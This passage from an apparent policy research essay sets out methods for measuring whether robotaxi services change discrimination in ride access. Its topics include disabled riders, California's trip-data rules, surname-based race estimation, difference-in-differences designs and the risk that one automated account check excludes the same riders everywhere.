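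Suppose ride-hail drivers refuse 20 per cent of requests from people with folding wheelchairs and help on all the other trips. Robotaxis refuse nobody, but 30 per cent of these riders cannot stow the chair alone. The share of trips completed falls from 80 to 70 per cent overall, but it rises to 100 per cent for the majority who can stow the chair and falls to zero for the rest. This is relocation in the strict sense, because removing the driver ended both the refusals and the help. Researchers should report results separately for people who can stow a chair and people who can't.

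Robotaxi riders who use powered wheelchairs would also lose a driver's help, even if the vehicle can carry the wheelchair. Uber's *Drive with WAV* tells drivers of accessible vehicles that their riders "require assistance and need to be strapped in". An accessible robotaxi would need either an attendant or equipment that the rider can operate alone.

For blind riders, the test should record how long they take to find the car, how far the drop-off point is from the right door, and whether they get there without asking a passer-by. Waymo's app can make the car play a melody, sound its horn, and stop on the rider's side of the street. Randomly switching these features on and off would show how much of a driver's help they replace. Sighted testers should make the same trips, but an equal distance to the door would not make the service equal, because a sighted passenger dropped off a block away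 can see the building, while a blind passenger may not know which way to walk.

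## Getting company records and estimating riders' race

Test requests can measure common events, such as waits and cancellations, but not rare ones. Suppose a robotaxi company bans 2 in every 10,000 Black riders and 1 in every 10,000 white riders. Detecting the difference would take about 235,000 test accounts in each group, by the earlier formula. The company could count bans by race from its own records if it knew its riders' race, but raw ban rates would still be hard to interpret, for the reasons given earlier.

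Outsiders also can't measure unmet demand. A tester can record a quoted 25-minute wait, but only the company can count the people who saw that wait and closed the app. Quoted waits at quiet hours can suggest how a company positions its empty cars, but finding out where the cars went requires the company's records.

### What California collects

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) requires robotaxi operators to report every ride request, including the time, the census tract where the customer made it, whether a car came, and the reason if none did. For completed trips, operators must also report the pickup and drop-off tracts and times, the vehicle's identification number, and the miles it drove empty beforehand.

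Anyone with the full records could work out much of how an operator positions its empty cars. Suppose a car drops a passenger downtown at 2.10 a.m., drives four miles empty, accepts a request at 2.40 and then drives half a mile to the pickup in an outlying district. The car was already near the pickup when it accepted, so it had left downtown to wait there. Repeating this for every car would show where the fleet waits at each hour, except in places where nobody requests a ride.

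The list doesn't include the rider's identity or race, the fare, or the people the company refused an account. It also leaves out anyone who saw that no cars were available and never made a request. Operators must explain how they have served low-income communities, but they do so in their own words.

CPUC's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles Deployment and Pilot* (2024) requires operators to report each complaint separately, with its time and place. Its examples of complaint types include accessibility and customer service but not racial discrimination, so a complaint about race could be filed under customer service. The commission declined to require operators to link incidents to individual trips.

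### What the public can see

| Record | Reported to California by robotaxi operators | Published by California | Published by Chicago for ride-hail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed trips | Each trip | Monthly totals | Each trip |
| Requests that got no car | Each request, with the reason | Overall share | No |
| Trips by census tract | Yes | Redacted | Yes, with some tracts hidden |
| Fare | Only whether there was one | Share of trips with a fare | Rounded to $2.50 |
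| Empty miles | For each trip | Monthly totals | No |
| Rider's race | No | No | No |
| Refused or closed accounts | No | No | No |

Waymo and Zoox have claimed that parts of their reports are confidential, and they redact those parts from the public versions, which CPUC posts while it reviews the claims. In August 2026, CPUC still listed Waymo's claims about its spring 2022 report as under review. Published figures can also change. In February 2026, Zoox corrected errors in its 2025 reports, including errors in whether some requests were recorded as leading to a trip.

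The most thorough study of the public data shows how little information the redactions leave. Abdelhalim's *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* (2026) uses monthly totals for 13.8 million Waymo trips between August 2023 and December 2025. The cars carried a passenger for only about 54 per cent of their miles. Empty miles per trip fell from 5.1 to 2.8, and the share of miles driven to pickups also fell. Abdelhalim thinks a larger fleet probably allowed Waymo to spread its cars more evenly across the service area.

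That is plausible, but monthly totals can't confirm it. Suppose nine in ten trips start downtown. If cars drive one mile to reach those passengers and two miles to reach everyone else, the average is 1.1 miles. If the distances change to 0.7 miles downtown and three miles elsewhere, the average falls to 0.93 miles, even though passengers outside downtown get worse service.

Unfilled requests raise the same problem. According to Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports*, Waymo received 3.9 million requests in California in the last quarter of 2025 and filled 95.5 per cent, leaving about 175,000 unfilled. The overall failure rate of 4.5 per cent could be the same in every district, or it could be 8 per cent in districts that together make one request in eight and 4 per cent in the rest.

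Chicago publishes much more about where trips go and what they cost, but only for completed trips. To protect riders' privacy, it hides the census tract when very few trips start or end there in the same 15 minutes. This removes detail about the places and times where a researcher would most want to look for a shortage of cars.

### Rule changes in 2026

California nearly gave researchers ride-hail data to compare with its robotaxi data. CPUC's *Decision Resolving Pending Transportation Network Company Claims of Confidentiality Regarding Information* (2025) ordered Uber, Lyft and two smaller companies to publish their trip records for 2021 to 2024, including pickup and drop-off tracts, times to the nearest half-hour and the amount paid. Lyft asked for a rehearing, and in October 2025 the commission suspended most of the order.

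In July 2026 the CPUC agreed in its *Order Granting Limited Rehearing of Decision 25-08-035* (2026) that it had used the wrong legal test. It had found that the records were trade secrets, then weighed the public's interest in seeing them against the companies' interest in secrecy. California law instead protects a trade secret unless withholding it would "conceal fraud or otherwise work injustice". Anyone seeking the records must show specifically why they are necessary. The commission will also reconsider whether publishing them would invade anyone's privacy and whether rounding the times is enough protection.

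A general wish to study fairness probably won't meet that test. A researcher who has already found longer waits in Black districts and needs the records to learn why would have a better argument. Tests run from outside the company may therefore be most useful as grounds for demanding its data.

A second change, proposed by one of the commissioners in *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026), would make maps of approved operating areas public for two more of the state's robotaxi programmes. Tesla objected that this information contains trade secrets, although the state's motor vehicle department already posts much of it. The proposal has no legal effect unless the commission adopts it.

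An approved area can be larger than the area in service at a given hour. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) states that the company may change operating areas "for some or all of its AVs at various times". A district could have service at noon but not at midnight, and only hourly trip records or repeated test requests would reveal that.

### Estimating race from surname and address

Companies seldom record riders' race, so even complete trip records would not show a racial gap directly. Asking riders is the most accurate method, but those who answer may differ from those who don't. Researchers often estimate race instead, with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. It uses census figures on the racial make-up of people with each common surname and of the residents of each district:

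$$P(r\mid s,g)=\frac{P(r\mid s)\,P(g\mid r)}{\sum_{k}P(k\mid s)\,P(g\mid k)}$$

Here $P(r\mid s)$ is the share of people with surname $s$ who belong to group $r$, and $P(g\mid r)$ is the share of group $r$ who live in district $g$. The sum in the denominator runs over all groups.

In the invented city with four districts, 50 per cent of Black residents and 5 per cent of white residents live in the Southside. Suppose 40 per cent of people with a certain surname are Black and 60 per cent are white. The chance that a Southside resident with that surname is Black is (0.4 × 0.5) / (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.05), or 87 per cent. For someone with the same surname in the outer suburbs, home to 20 per cent of Black residents and 35 per cent of white residents, the chance is 28 per cent.

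The method is less accurate for Black Americans than for Hispanic or Asian Americans, because Black and white Americans share many surnames. It also needs a home address, which a robotaxi company may not have. A billing postcode, or the place where most of a rider's late-night trips end, is a less reliable substitute.

### Airbnb's Project Lighthouse

In 2020 Airbnb started Project Lighthouse with the civil-rights group Color of Change to learn how its hosts treated guests they took to be Black. That perception depends on how a guest's profile looks to a stranger, so an outside contractor looks at American users' first names and profile photos and records the race it perceives. Airbnb removes account details and groups similar records before combining them with these labels, so that its staff cannot look up the label for a particular guest.

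The company's technical paper, *Measuring discrepancies in Airbnb guest acceptance rates using anonymized demographic data* (2020), calls this safeguard p-sensitive k-anonymity. At least $k$ people must share each combination of other details in the data, and those people must include at least $p$ different perceived races. Without the second condition, if everyone in such a group had the same perceived race, anyone who knew that a guest was in the group would learn the guest's too.

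Airbnb published its first results in December 2022. In 2021, guests perceived to be white succeeded in 94.1 per cent of attempts to book, and guests perceived to be Black in 91.4 per cent. This gap of 2.7 percentage points means that attempts by guests perceived to be Black failed about 46 per cent more often (8.6 per cent against 5.9). The comparison doesn't isolate hosts' bias, since the two groups may differ in their past reviews or in where they want to stay. One of Airbnb's remedies was to let more guests use Instant Book, which confirms a stay without the host's approval.

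For a robotaxi company, perceived race is the right measure for decisions by staff who see the rider, such as those who review camera footage. It is less relevant to where empty cars wait, because the software that positions them doesn't use riders' appearance.

### What errors do to the gap

Suppose drivers cancel on 10 per cent of Black riders and 4 per cent of white riders, a true gap of six points. A researcher estimates each rider's race, and 20 per cent of the people placed in each group belong to the other. If the errors are unrelated to how drivers treat people, the measured rates are

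$$0.8\times10+0.2\times4=8.8\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.8\times4+0.2\times10=5.2$$

The measured gap is 3.6 points. In general, the measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by one minus the sum of the two error rates. That factor is 0.6 here, so dividing 3.6 by 0.6 gives the true gap of six points. Detecting a 3.6-point gap takes about 2.8 times as many records as detecting a six-point gap.

The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of the error rate. The corrected gap is 4.5 points if the assumed error rate is 10 per cent in each group, but nine points if it is 30 per cent. It is therefore worth checking the labels by asking a sample of riders their race.

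### When the rule is geographic

Estimating race from addresses is riskier when the company's rule depends on location, because the address then affects both the estimated race and how the rider is treated. Suppose everyone in the Southside waits ten minutes for a car and everyone else in the invented city waits five. Half the Black residents live in the Southside, so Black residents wait 7.5 minutes on average. White residents wait 5.25 minutes on average, so the true gap is 2.25 minutes.

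A researcher who has only people's addresses labels everyone by the majority race in their district. All 60,000 Southside residents become "Black" and everyone else "white", and the gap appears to be five minutes. The labels are wrong for 17 per cent of the first group and 21 per cent of the second. These error rates are similar to those in the previous example, but here the errors more than double the gap instead of shrinking it. Dividing by 0.6 would inflate the estimate further. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar overstatement in mortgage data when each applicant is assigned to a single race.

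Using probabilities instead of labels helps. If the researcher counts each Southside resident as five-sixths Black and one-sixth white, and treats the other districts the same way, the averages come out at exactly 7.5 and 5.25 minutes. But this works only because everyone within each district waits equally long.

District averages would mislead if the service boundary followed a racial line inside a district. In the earlier coverage example, the service area included 20 per cent of the Southside's residents. Using district averages assumes that it covered 20 per cent of each race there, which gives a citywide coverage ratio of 0.66. If the covered corner were home to all 10,000 of the Southside's white residents and only 2,000 of its Black residents, the service would cover 32 per cent of the city's Black residents and 65 per cent of its white residents, a ratio of 0.49.

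For service areas and waits, comparing the smallest available census areas is therefore better than guessing each rider's race. For bans and other decisions about individuals, a researcher can compare riders within the same district, using their own answers about race where possible.

### Test accounts and the law

Researchers without company records may need test accounts, which often break a company's terms. The main American case on whether breaking those terms is a crime is *Sandvig v. Barr*, decided by a federal court in Washington, DC, in March 2020. Christo Wilson, a computer scientist who has audited ride-hail prices, and his colleague Alan Mislove planned to create false accounts on hiring websites to test for discrimination. They feared prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to exceed authorised access to a computer. The judge ruled that breaking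 a website's terms does not by itself violate the act, and dismissed the case because the researchers therefore did not risk prosecution under it.

Other courts do not have to follow that ruling, but later developments support it. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are entitled to see information do not exceed their authorised access merely by using it for an improper purpose. The Court left open whether a contract alone can put information off limits. In 2022 the Justice Department announced that creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites would not by itself justify federal charges.

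A company can still sue for breach of contract or close the accounts, as Uber did in Boston. In 2022 a federal court found that the data firm hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping profiles and using false accounts. A researcher who pays for every ride causes less harm than a commercial scraper, but could still face an expensive lawsuit. Using false identities also creates risks with banks and under state laws. The safest approach is to recruit volunteers who use their own names and accounts and agree to share their trip histories.

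### Who should see the records

The companies' objections have some merit. A competitor could use Waymo's trip counts by district to decide where to start a service. Detailed trip records can also expose riders, since a pickup near a clinic at an unusual hour may identify someone even if the record has no name. But both objections apply to publishing the records, and a regulator can measure a gap without publishing them.

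The CPUC already receives the trip data, and it concluded in a 2024 decision that the data would allow it to evaluate whether operators were acting "in a nondiscriminatory manner". Its staff could combine the records with census data and publish average waits and unfilled requests for groups of districts with similar racial make-up. Grouping the districts would reveal little to competitors about any one of them. Waymo argued that operators should be able to present evidence before the commission reaches conclusions about disabled riders' access, and the commission agreed. Operators should have the same chance to respond to a racial gap.

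Waiting for companies to volunteer data is less reliable, because they can leave out their worst results. In 2026 Waymo first claimed that its figures on cars that had got stuck were confidential, then released them but limited the disclosure to "this specific instance".

An independent auditor could examine records that the regulator doesn't collect, such as refused accounts, bans and camera reviews. Meta's 2022 settlement with the Justice Department over housing advertisements is a precedent. Meta agreed to reduce racial differences between the people eligible to see an advertisement and those who saw it. It estimates race from surnames and locations, with added privacy protection, and an outside reviewer checks its results.

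Such audits need to be compulsory. New York City requires employers to publish bias audits of automated hiring tools, but largely lets them decide whether the law covers their tools. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. For robotaxis, the regulator should choose the auditor, define the outcomes in advance and require the company to hand over raw records, because a company that supplies only summaries has already decided which requests and riders to count.

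## Adding the results up: fallen, moved or unchanged

Tests at the seven channels measure gaps in shares of residents, minutes and dollars, which can't be added together. But every channel affects whether people can get where they need to go, so a sensible overall outcome is the chance that a person who needs a trip gets it within a set time and at a set price, such as 20 minutes and $25.

The definition refers to people who need a trip because someone outside the service area or without an account never requests one. A researcher can draw the trips from a household survey that asks about journeys people gave up as well as those they made. For group $g$, the outcome is

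$$O_g=C_g\times A_g\times M_g$$

Here $C_g$ is the share of the group's needed trips that fall inside the service area, $A_g$ is the share of those trips whose riders can hold an account, and $M_g$ is the share of the remaining trips that the service completes within the wait and fare limits. A wheelchair user who cannot board lowers $M_g$, and a ban lowers $A_g$ by excluding all of the rider's later trips. The shares can be multiplied even if the channels are related, because each share covers only the trips that got past the previous channel.

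The price limit matters a good deal. *Steering Autonomous Vehicles Toward Equity* found that, in most of its scenarios for Atlanta and Los Angeles, driverless ride-hail meaningfully widened access to jobs and amenities only if fares were less than half the usual fare for human-driven ride-hail. A study should therefore repeat the calculation with a limit well below today's fares.

### The same robotaxis, two verdicts

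In this invented example, anyone can open an account with the human-driven service, but its drivers complete fewer of group B's requests. The robotaxis treat every request alike but have a smaller service area and a stricter account check.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human service: inside the area | 99% | 99% | 0 |
| Human service: requests completed | 95% | 88% | 7 |
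| Human service overall | 94.05% | 87.12% | 6.9 |
| Robotaxis: inside the area | 80% | 65% | 15 |
| Robotaxis: able to open an account | 99% | 97% | 2 |
| Robotaxis: requests completed | 96% | 96% | 0 |
| Robotaxis overall | 76.03% | 60.53% | 15.5 |
| Either service | 98.57% | 94.92% | 3.7 |

If the robotaxis replace the human service, the overall gap more than doubles, from 6.9 points to 15.5. This is relocation if removing the driver also made the boundary and the account check necessary. Nearly all of the new gap comes from the boundary. Extending the service to 80 per cent of group B's trips would cut the gap to 1.5 points, while admitting both groups at the same rate would cut it only to 14.3.

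The last row assumes that the human service continues unchanged and that anyone the robotaxis fail to serve can use it instead. A person then goes without a trip only if both services fail. That happens 5.1 per cent of the time for group B (39.5 per cent × 12.9 per cent) and 1.4 per cent of the time for group A. The gap is 3.7 points, a little over half of what it was before the robotaxis. The verdict on the same robotaxi service therefore depends on whether it replaces human drivers or adds to them.

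Even the second verdict depends on whether the gap is expressed as a difference or a ratio. Group B went without a trip 2.2 times as often as group A before the robotaxis and 3.6 times as often afterwards, because failures fell by a larger proportion for group A. Trips now fail less often for both groups, so "fallen" is the fairer description, but a critic could accurately quote the rise in the ratio. Publishing each group's rate lets readers calculate both measures.

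### When both services fail the same people

The 3.7 points also depend on the two services failing independently. *Picking on the Same Person*, by Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), gives a way to check this, which for two services is

$$H=\frac{\text{share of people whom both services fail}}{\text{first failure rate}\times\text{second failure rate}}$$

A value of 1 means the failures overlap only as much as expected by chance. For taxis and robotaxis, the value is probably higher. Drivers may cancel most in low-density areas, as they did in Boston, and robotaxis are likely to leave out the same areas. Someone without a payment card may be unable to use either service. In the extreme case, the robotaxis fail everyone the human service fails. $H$ is then 2.5 for group B, and the gap returns to 6.9 points, because the robotaxis have carried only people who could already get a ride.

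Average failure rates cannot show whether both services fail on the same trips. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) describes two hiring markets that both wrongly reject 20 per cent of good applicants, but only one leaves anyone jobless. To measure $H$, a researcher has to try both services for the same list of trips and count how often both fail.

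### What robotaxis do to the supply of drivers

Real cities will fall somewhere between replacement and addition. Suppose the human service keeps only a share $k$ of its former success rate with both groups. In the example, the gap is then $15.5-11.8k$ points. It returns to its original size when the human service has lost 28 per cent of the trips it used to complete ($k = 0.72$). Group B is worse off than before the robotaxis came once the loss passes 23 per cent. At that point the gap is 6.3 points, smaller than it was originally only because group A has lost more than group B.

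The loss may also be uneven. UCLA Anderson Review's *Uber's Conundrum* describes a simulation of New York by Castro, Gao and Martin, based on 1.1 million midday trips in January 2020. In their model, the company gives robotaxis the best fares because it has already paid for the cars. Drivers earn less, some quit, and the robotaxis stay where demand is highest. With 13,000 human drivers, 93 per cent of people who asked for a ride got one, compared with 84 per cent when 9,000 robotaxis had replaced all the drivers. Service fell by about 5 per cent in Times Square and 13 per cent in Stapleton, on Staten Island. In some suburbs, waits rose by an average of 20 minutes. Customers in the model wait no longer than that, so hardly anyone there can have got a car.

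If the human service in the invented example declined by 5 per cent for group A and 13 per cent for group B, the gap between people with access to either service would be 7.0 points, about the same as at the start. This is only an illustration, because the New York figures describe the whole service and not just its human drivers. The simulation also assumes that one company dispatches both kinds of car, as Uber does in Austin and Atlanta. Where Waymo runs its own app, it does not control which fares human drivers get. The review mentions another study in which robotaxis need not harm drivers, and may help them, depending on how the company assigns trips.

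Evidence from real cities is mixed. In January 2026, Gridwise Analytics (2026) reported that drivers' trips per hour were falling nearly twice as fast in cities with robotaxis, and that hourly pay was falling in three of the five it analysed while rising nationwide. Gridwise's later report, *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever*, shows that San Francisco drivers' quarterly earnings rose 16 per cent over the two years to the second quarter of 2026. But Los Angeles drivers have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived, according to Gridwise data cited in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026).

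Atlanta's rideshare drivers also complain of lower pay, longer waits between rides and fewer fares, and want a fee of 50 cents to $1 on each robotaxi ride, according to Axios' *Atlanta rideshare drivers push back against robotaxis* (2026). Liza Ramsey of the drivers' union said the union had no hard data, only drivers' complaints and screenshots of their earnings (Landymore, *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay*, 2026).

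One of Gridwise's findings suggests that the apps are trying to keep their drivers. The apps' share of the fare fell by 17.6 per cent in the robotaxi cities and rose by 6.9 per cent elsewhere. The simulated company behaves similarly when service gets too poor, giving drivers more of the trips until it has enough robotaxis to do without them. But Gridwise warns that its figures cannot separate the effect of robotaxis from other changes in those markets.

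None of these figures shows how many drivers are available in each district at each hour, which is what matters to riders. Fewer trips per hour can shorten waits for a while, because more drivers are idle, until some of them quit. Losing those drivers would hurt far more people than use robotaxis. A USC Schaeffer Center survey of 1,280 Los Angeles County residents in spring 2026 found that only a small minority used services like Waymo.

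### Comparing neighbourhoods before and after a launch

Robotaxi companies add neighbourhoods in stages, which gives researchers something close to an experiment. They can compare the change in the overall outcome where the service has just arrived with the change over the same months where people are still waiting for it. Economists call this difference-in-differences:

$$\text{effect}=(\text{after}-\text{before})_{\text{served}}-(\text{after}-\text{before})_{\text{waiting}}$$

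Suppose group B's chance of getting a trip rises from 80 to 90 per cent in the newly served neighbourhoods and from 80 to 83 per cent in those still waiting for service. The launch then added seven percentage points for group B. If the same calculation gives three points for group A, the launch narrowed the gap by four points.

This is right only if, without the launch, the outcome would have changed by the same amount in both sets of neighbourhoods, an assumption economists call parallel trends. We can't check it directly because we can't see what would have happened without the launch, but it is hard to believe if the outcome was already diverging between the two sets in the months before.

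The assumption is most doubtful when a company picks neighbourhoods because of recent results there, a problem that *When Do Outcome Driven Treatments Break Parallel Trends?* (2022) examines. An operator might expand into districts where ride-hail waits have just been unusually long, taking that as a sign of unmet demand. Some of those waits would have been long by chance and would have shortened anyway, but the comparison would count that improvement as an effect of the robotaxis. This mistake is easier to spot with a year of earlier data than with a month.

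Neighbourhoods still on the waiting list are a natural comparison because a company that plans to serve them presumably thinks they resemble the ones it already serves. But *Distributional Difference-in-Differences Models with Multiple Time Periods* (2024) cautions that places awaiting a change may behave differently before it arrives. With robotaxis, the more likely problem is that drivers move or quit. If drivers who lose fares downtown go to work in the waiting districts, service there improves and the launch looks worse than it was. If they stop driving, service declines in both kinds of district and the comparison doesn't show the harm. A researcher therefore also needs a comparison with similar cities that have no robotaxis.

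When districts launch the service at different dates, an ordinary regression may compare newer districts with ones that already have it. For example, the benefit in each district might start at two points and grow to six within a year. When a second district launches a year after the first and gains two points, the first has gained four over the same period. The regression would then partly rely on a comparison in which the new launch seems to leave riders two points worse off. Comparing each new district only with districts that don't have the service yet avoids this problem. *Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2025) gives practical guidance on designs with staggered dates.

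Researchers have studied ride-hail in this way before. According to Fortune (2017), an Oxford analysis compared Uber's arrival dates in different American cities with census data on workers. It found that the number of people employed as drivers rose as Uber arrived, although many taxi drivers seemed to be earning less. *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies* (2026) used the staged introduction of a new pay policy for Lyft drivers. It found that when drivers worked more, riders opened the app more often and completed more of the rides they requested. The preliminary results also suggest that doubling both drivers' hours and riders' demand would more than double the number of rides. If that also works in reverse, a city that loses a tenth of its drivers, and some of its riders with them, could lose more than a tenth of its rides.

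### A short delay against a permanent ban

The overall outcome is crude because it counts a 19-minute wait as a success and a 21-minute wait as a failure. It also treats a hundred people who each miss one trip the same as one person who misses a hundred trips. To compare such different harms, a researcher has to weight them.

Suppose riders in group B have five more cancellations per hundred requests than riders in group A, and each cancellation delays the rider by five minutes. Group B also has ten more permanent bans per 10,000 riders. Everyone needs 100 trips a year, and a banned rider takes the bus, which adds 40 minutes to each trip. The average rider in group B loses 25 minutes a year to the extra cancellations and only four minutes to the extra bans, but each banned rider loses about 67 hours.

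The cancellations account for about six times as much lost time as the bans. Few people would compare the two harms on total time alone, because 25 minutes spread over a year is a nuisance, while 67 hours could lead to someone losing a job. Publishing the weight at which the verdict changes lets readers judge for themselves. Here, the bans are the larger harm if a minute lost to a ban counts more than 6.25 times as much as a minute lost to waiting.

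Choosing weights for groups raises the same difficulty. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues consider weighting groups by size, weighting them equally, and counting only the group that fares worst. They point out that weighting by size can hide the exclusion of a small minority. Wheelchair users are one such minority.

### Why to register channels and limits in advance

A researcher who chooses the time limit after seeing the data can pick one that supports the conclusion they want. Suppose waits follow an exponential distribution, with an average of five minutes for group A and seven for group B. The gap in the share of riders who get a car within five minutes is 12 points, the figure a critic would prefer. The gap is seven points within 15 minutes and one point within 30 minutes, and an operator would prefer the 30-minute figure.

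Seven channels, three time limits and two ways of expressing a gap give 42 comparisons. If the comparisons were independent and no real gap existed, the chance of at least one false positive would be 88 per cent.

The result can also depend on the unit of analysis. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied about four million job applications that the company pymetrics had screened with software. Under American employment guidelines, a group fails the test if its selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, by a statistically significant margin. Over all applications, the software recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the four-fifths threshold. When the researchers tested each position separately, 17.6 per cent of positions failed for Black applicants,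 or 10.6 per cent after correcting for the number of tests. A robotaxi company could similarly have a small gap nationally and large ones in several cities.

The researcher should therefore publish the main outcome, the time and price limits, the benchmark, the weights and the unit of analysis before collecting data. The plan should also say how small a change counts as "unchanged". If the margin is two points either way, the result counts as unchanged only if the whole confidence interval for the change in the gap lies within that margin. An interval from minus six to plus four is inconclusive, though it could easily be reported as "no significant change".

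### The argument that software is easier to inspect

Some scholars expect automation to help against discrimination even when the software starts out biased. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) starts by arguing that it is hard to prove why a person made a decision, because people lie about their reasons and often don't know them. Nobody can tell what an algorithm will do just by reading its code, but anyone with access can rerun it with one fact about the applicant changed.

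They also show how to divide a gap into its causes. Parts of it may come from the information the designers supplied, the goal they set and the way they trained the software, and the rest reflects real differences in the two groups' circumstances. Suppose a robotaxi fleet sends few cars to a Black district. An investigator with the company's software and data could correct the demand forecast to include people who had given up on ride-hail, then change the goal from revenue to completed trips. The investigator could measure how much of the gap each change removes, which nobody could do with several thousand human drivers.

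Software may sometimes need to use race to correct for discrimination. If drivers have given Black passengers unfairly low ratings, a program that ignores race has to treat a rating of 4.6 the same way for everyone. A program that uses race could learn that a Black passenger with a 4.6 causes no more trouble than a white passenger with a higher rating. Kleinberg and colleagues make this argument about college applicants whose teachers write biased references, and they concede that courts would be uncomfortable with using race this way.

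Kleinberg and colleagues' case depends on companies storing every component of an algorithm, including the training data, and opening it to examination, which robotaxi services do not yet do. Without such safeguards, they say, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now. In one respect this has already happened, because researchers needed only two phones and two invented names to expose discrimination by Uber's drivers, while the trip counts that would show where Waymo sends its cars are redacted. Kleinberg and colleagues also write mainly about screening decisions, in which software picks people from a pool. An account check fits that description, but people draw service maps, and their motives are as hard to prove as a driver's.

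### The worry that one system excludes the same people everywhere

A much lower refusal rate can leave many more people with no ride at all if the same people are refused every time. If each driver has a 12 per cent chance of turning a rider down, and drivers decide independently, three in a row will refuse only 0.2 per cent of the time. An account check that refuses 3 per cent of people will still refuse the same 3 per cent on the third attempt. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) describes such repeated refusals as a common concern about employers and lenders that share an algorithm, and Bommasani, Creel and colleagues call the result outcome homogenization.

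The hiring data from pymetrics give the best field evidence. Of the people who applied for ten positions, the software recommended rejecting 4 per cent from all ten. It recommended rejecting 41.8 per cent of applications on average, so independent decisions would have rejected only about 0.02 per cent of these people from all ten. When the researchers scored every applicant against every position, each applicant was recommended for at least one, which suggests that the people rejected ten times were not unsuited to every job. The researchers also re-examined an older experiment with 83,000 applications to large companies, and found that repeated rejections were about as common as independent decisions would produce.

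It is less clear how much systems must share before they tend to fail the same people. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues found that systems trained on the same data reliably failed the same people more often, but building them from the same underlying model had mixed effects. In the simulated job market of *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), exclusion was much worse when all firms used one model than when they used different models, even ones from the same developer. A second robotaxi company therefore offers some protection, as Zoox did for Nasser Mohamed, unless both companies buy their identity checks from the same supplier.

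Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that people with this worry overlook the number of places to fill. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people end up without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm, because a candidate who comes second at one firm can come first at the next. They add that a single algorithm may make discrimination easier to find and remove, an argument similar to that of Kleinberg and colleagues.

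They accept that the reply fails when everyone above a fixed score gets in, since one algorithm can then admit more people in total than another. The same distinction applies to a robotaxi service. Empty cars are like jobs, because a car that waits in one district cannot wait in another, and a second company with the same number of cars might only change who waits. Accounts are like admission by a fixed score. Accepting one more rider takes nothing from anybody else, so a company cannot excuse a wrongful refusal by saying that someone else would have been refused instead.

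For accounts, the case for automation depends on how quickly somebody finds and corrects the mistake. That can take years, as it did for Mohamed, and until then each new attempt to book has the same result.
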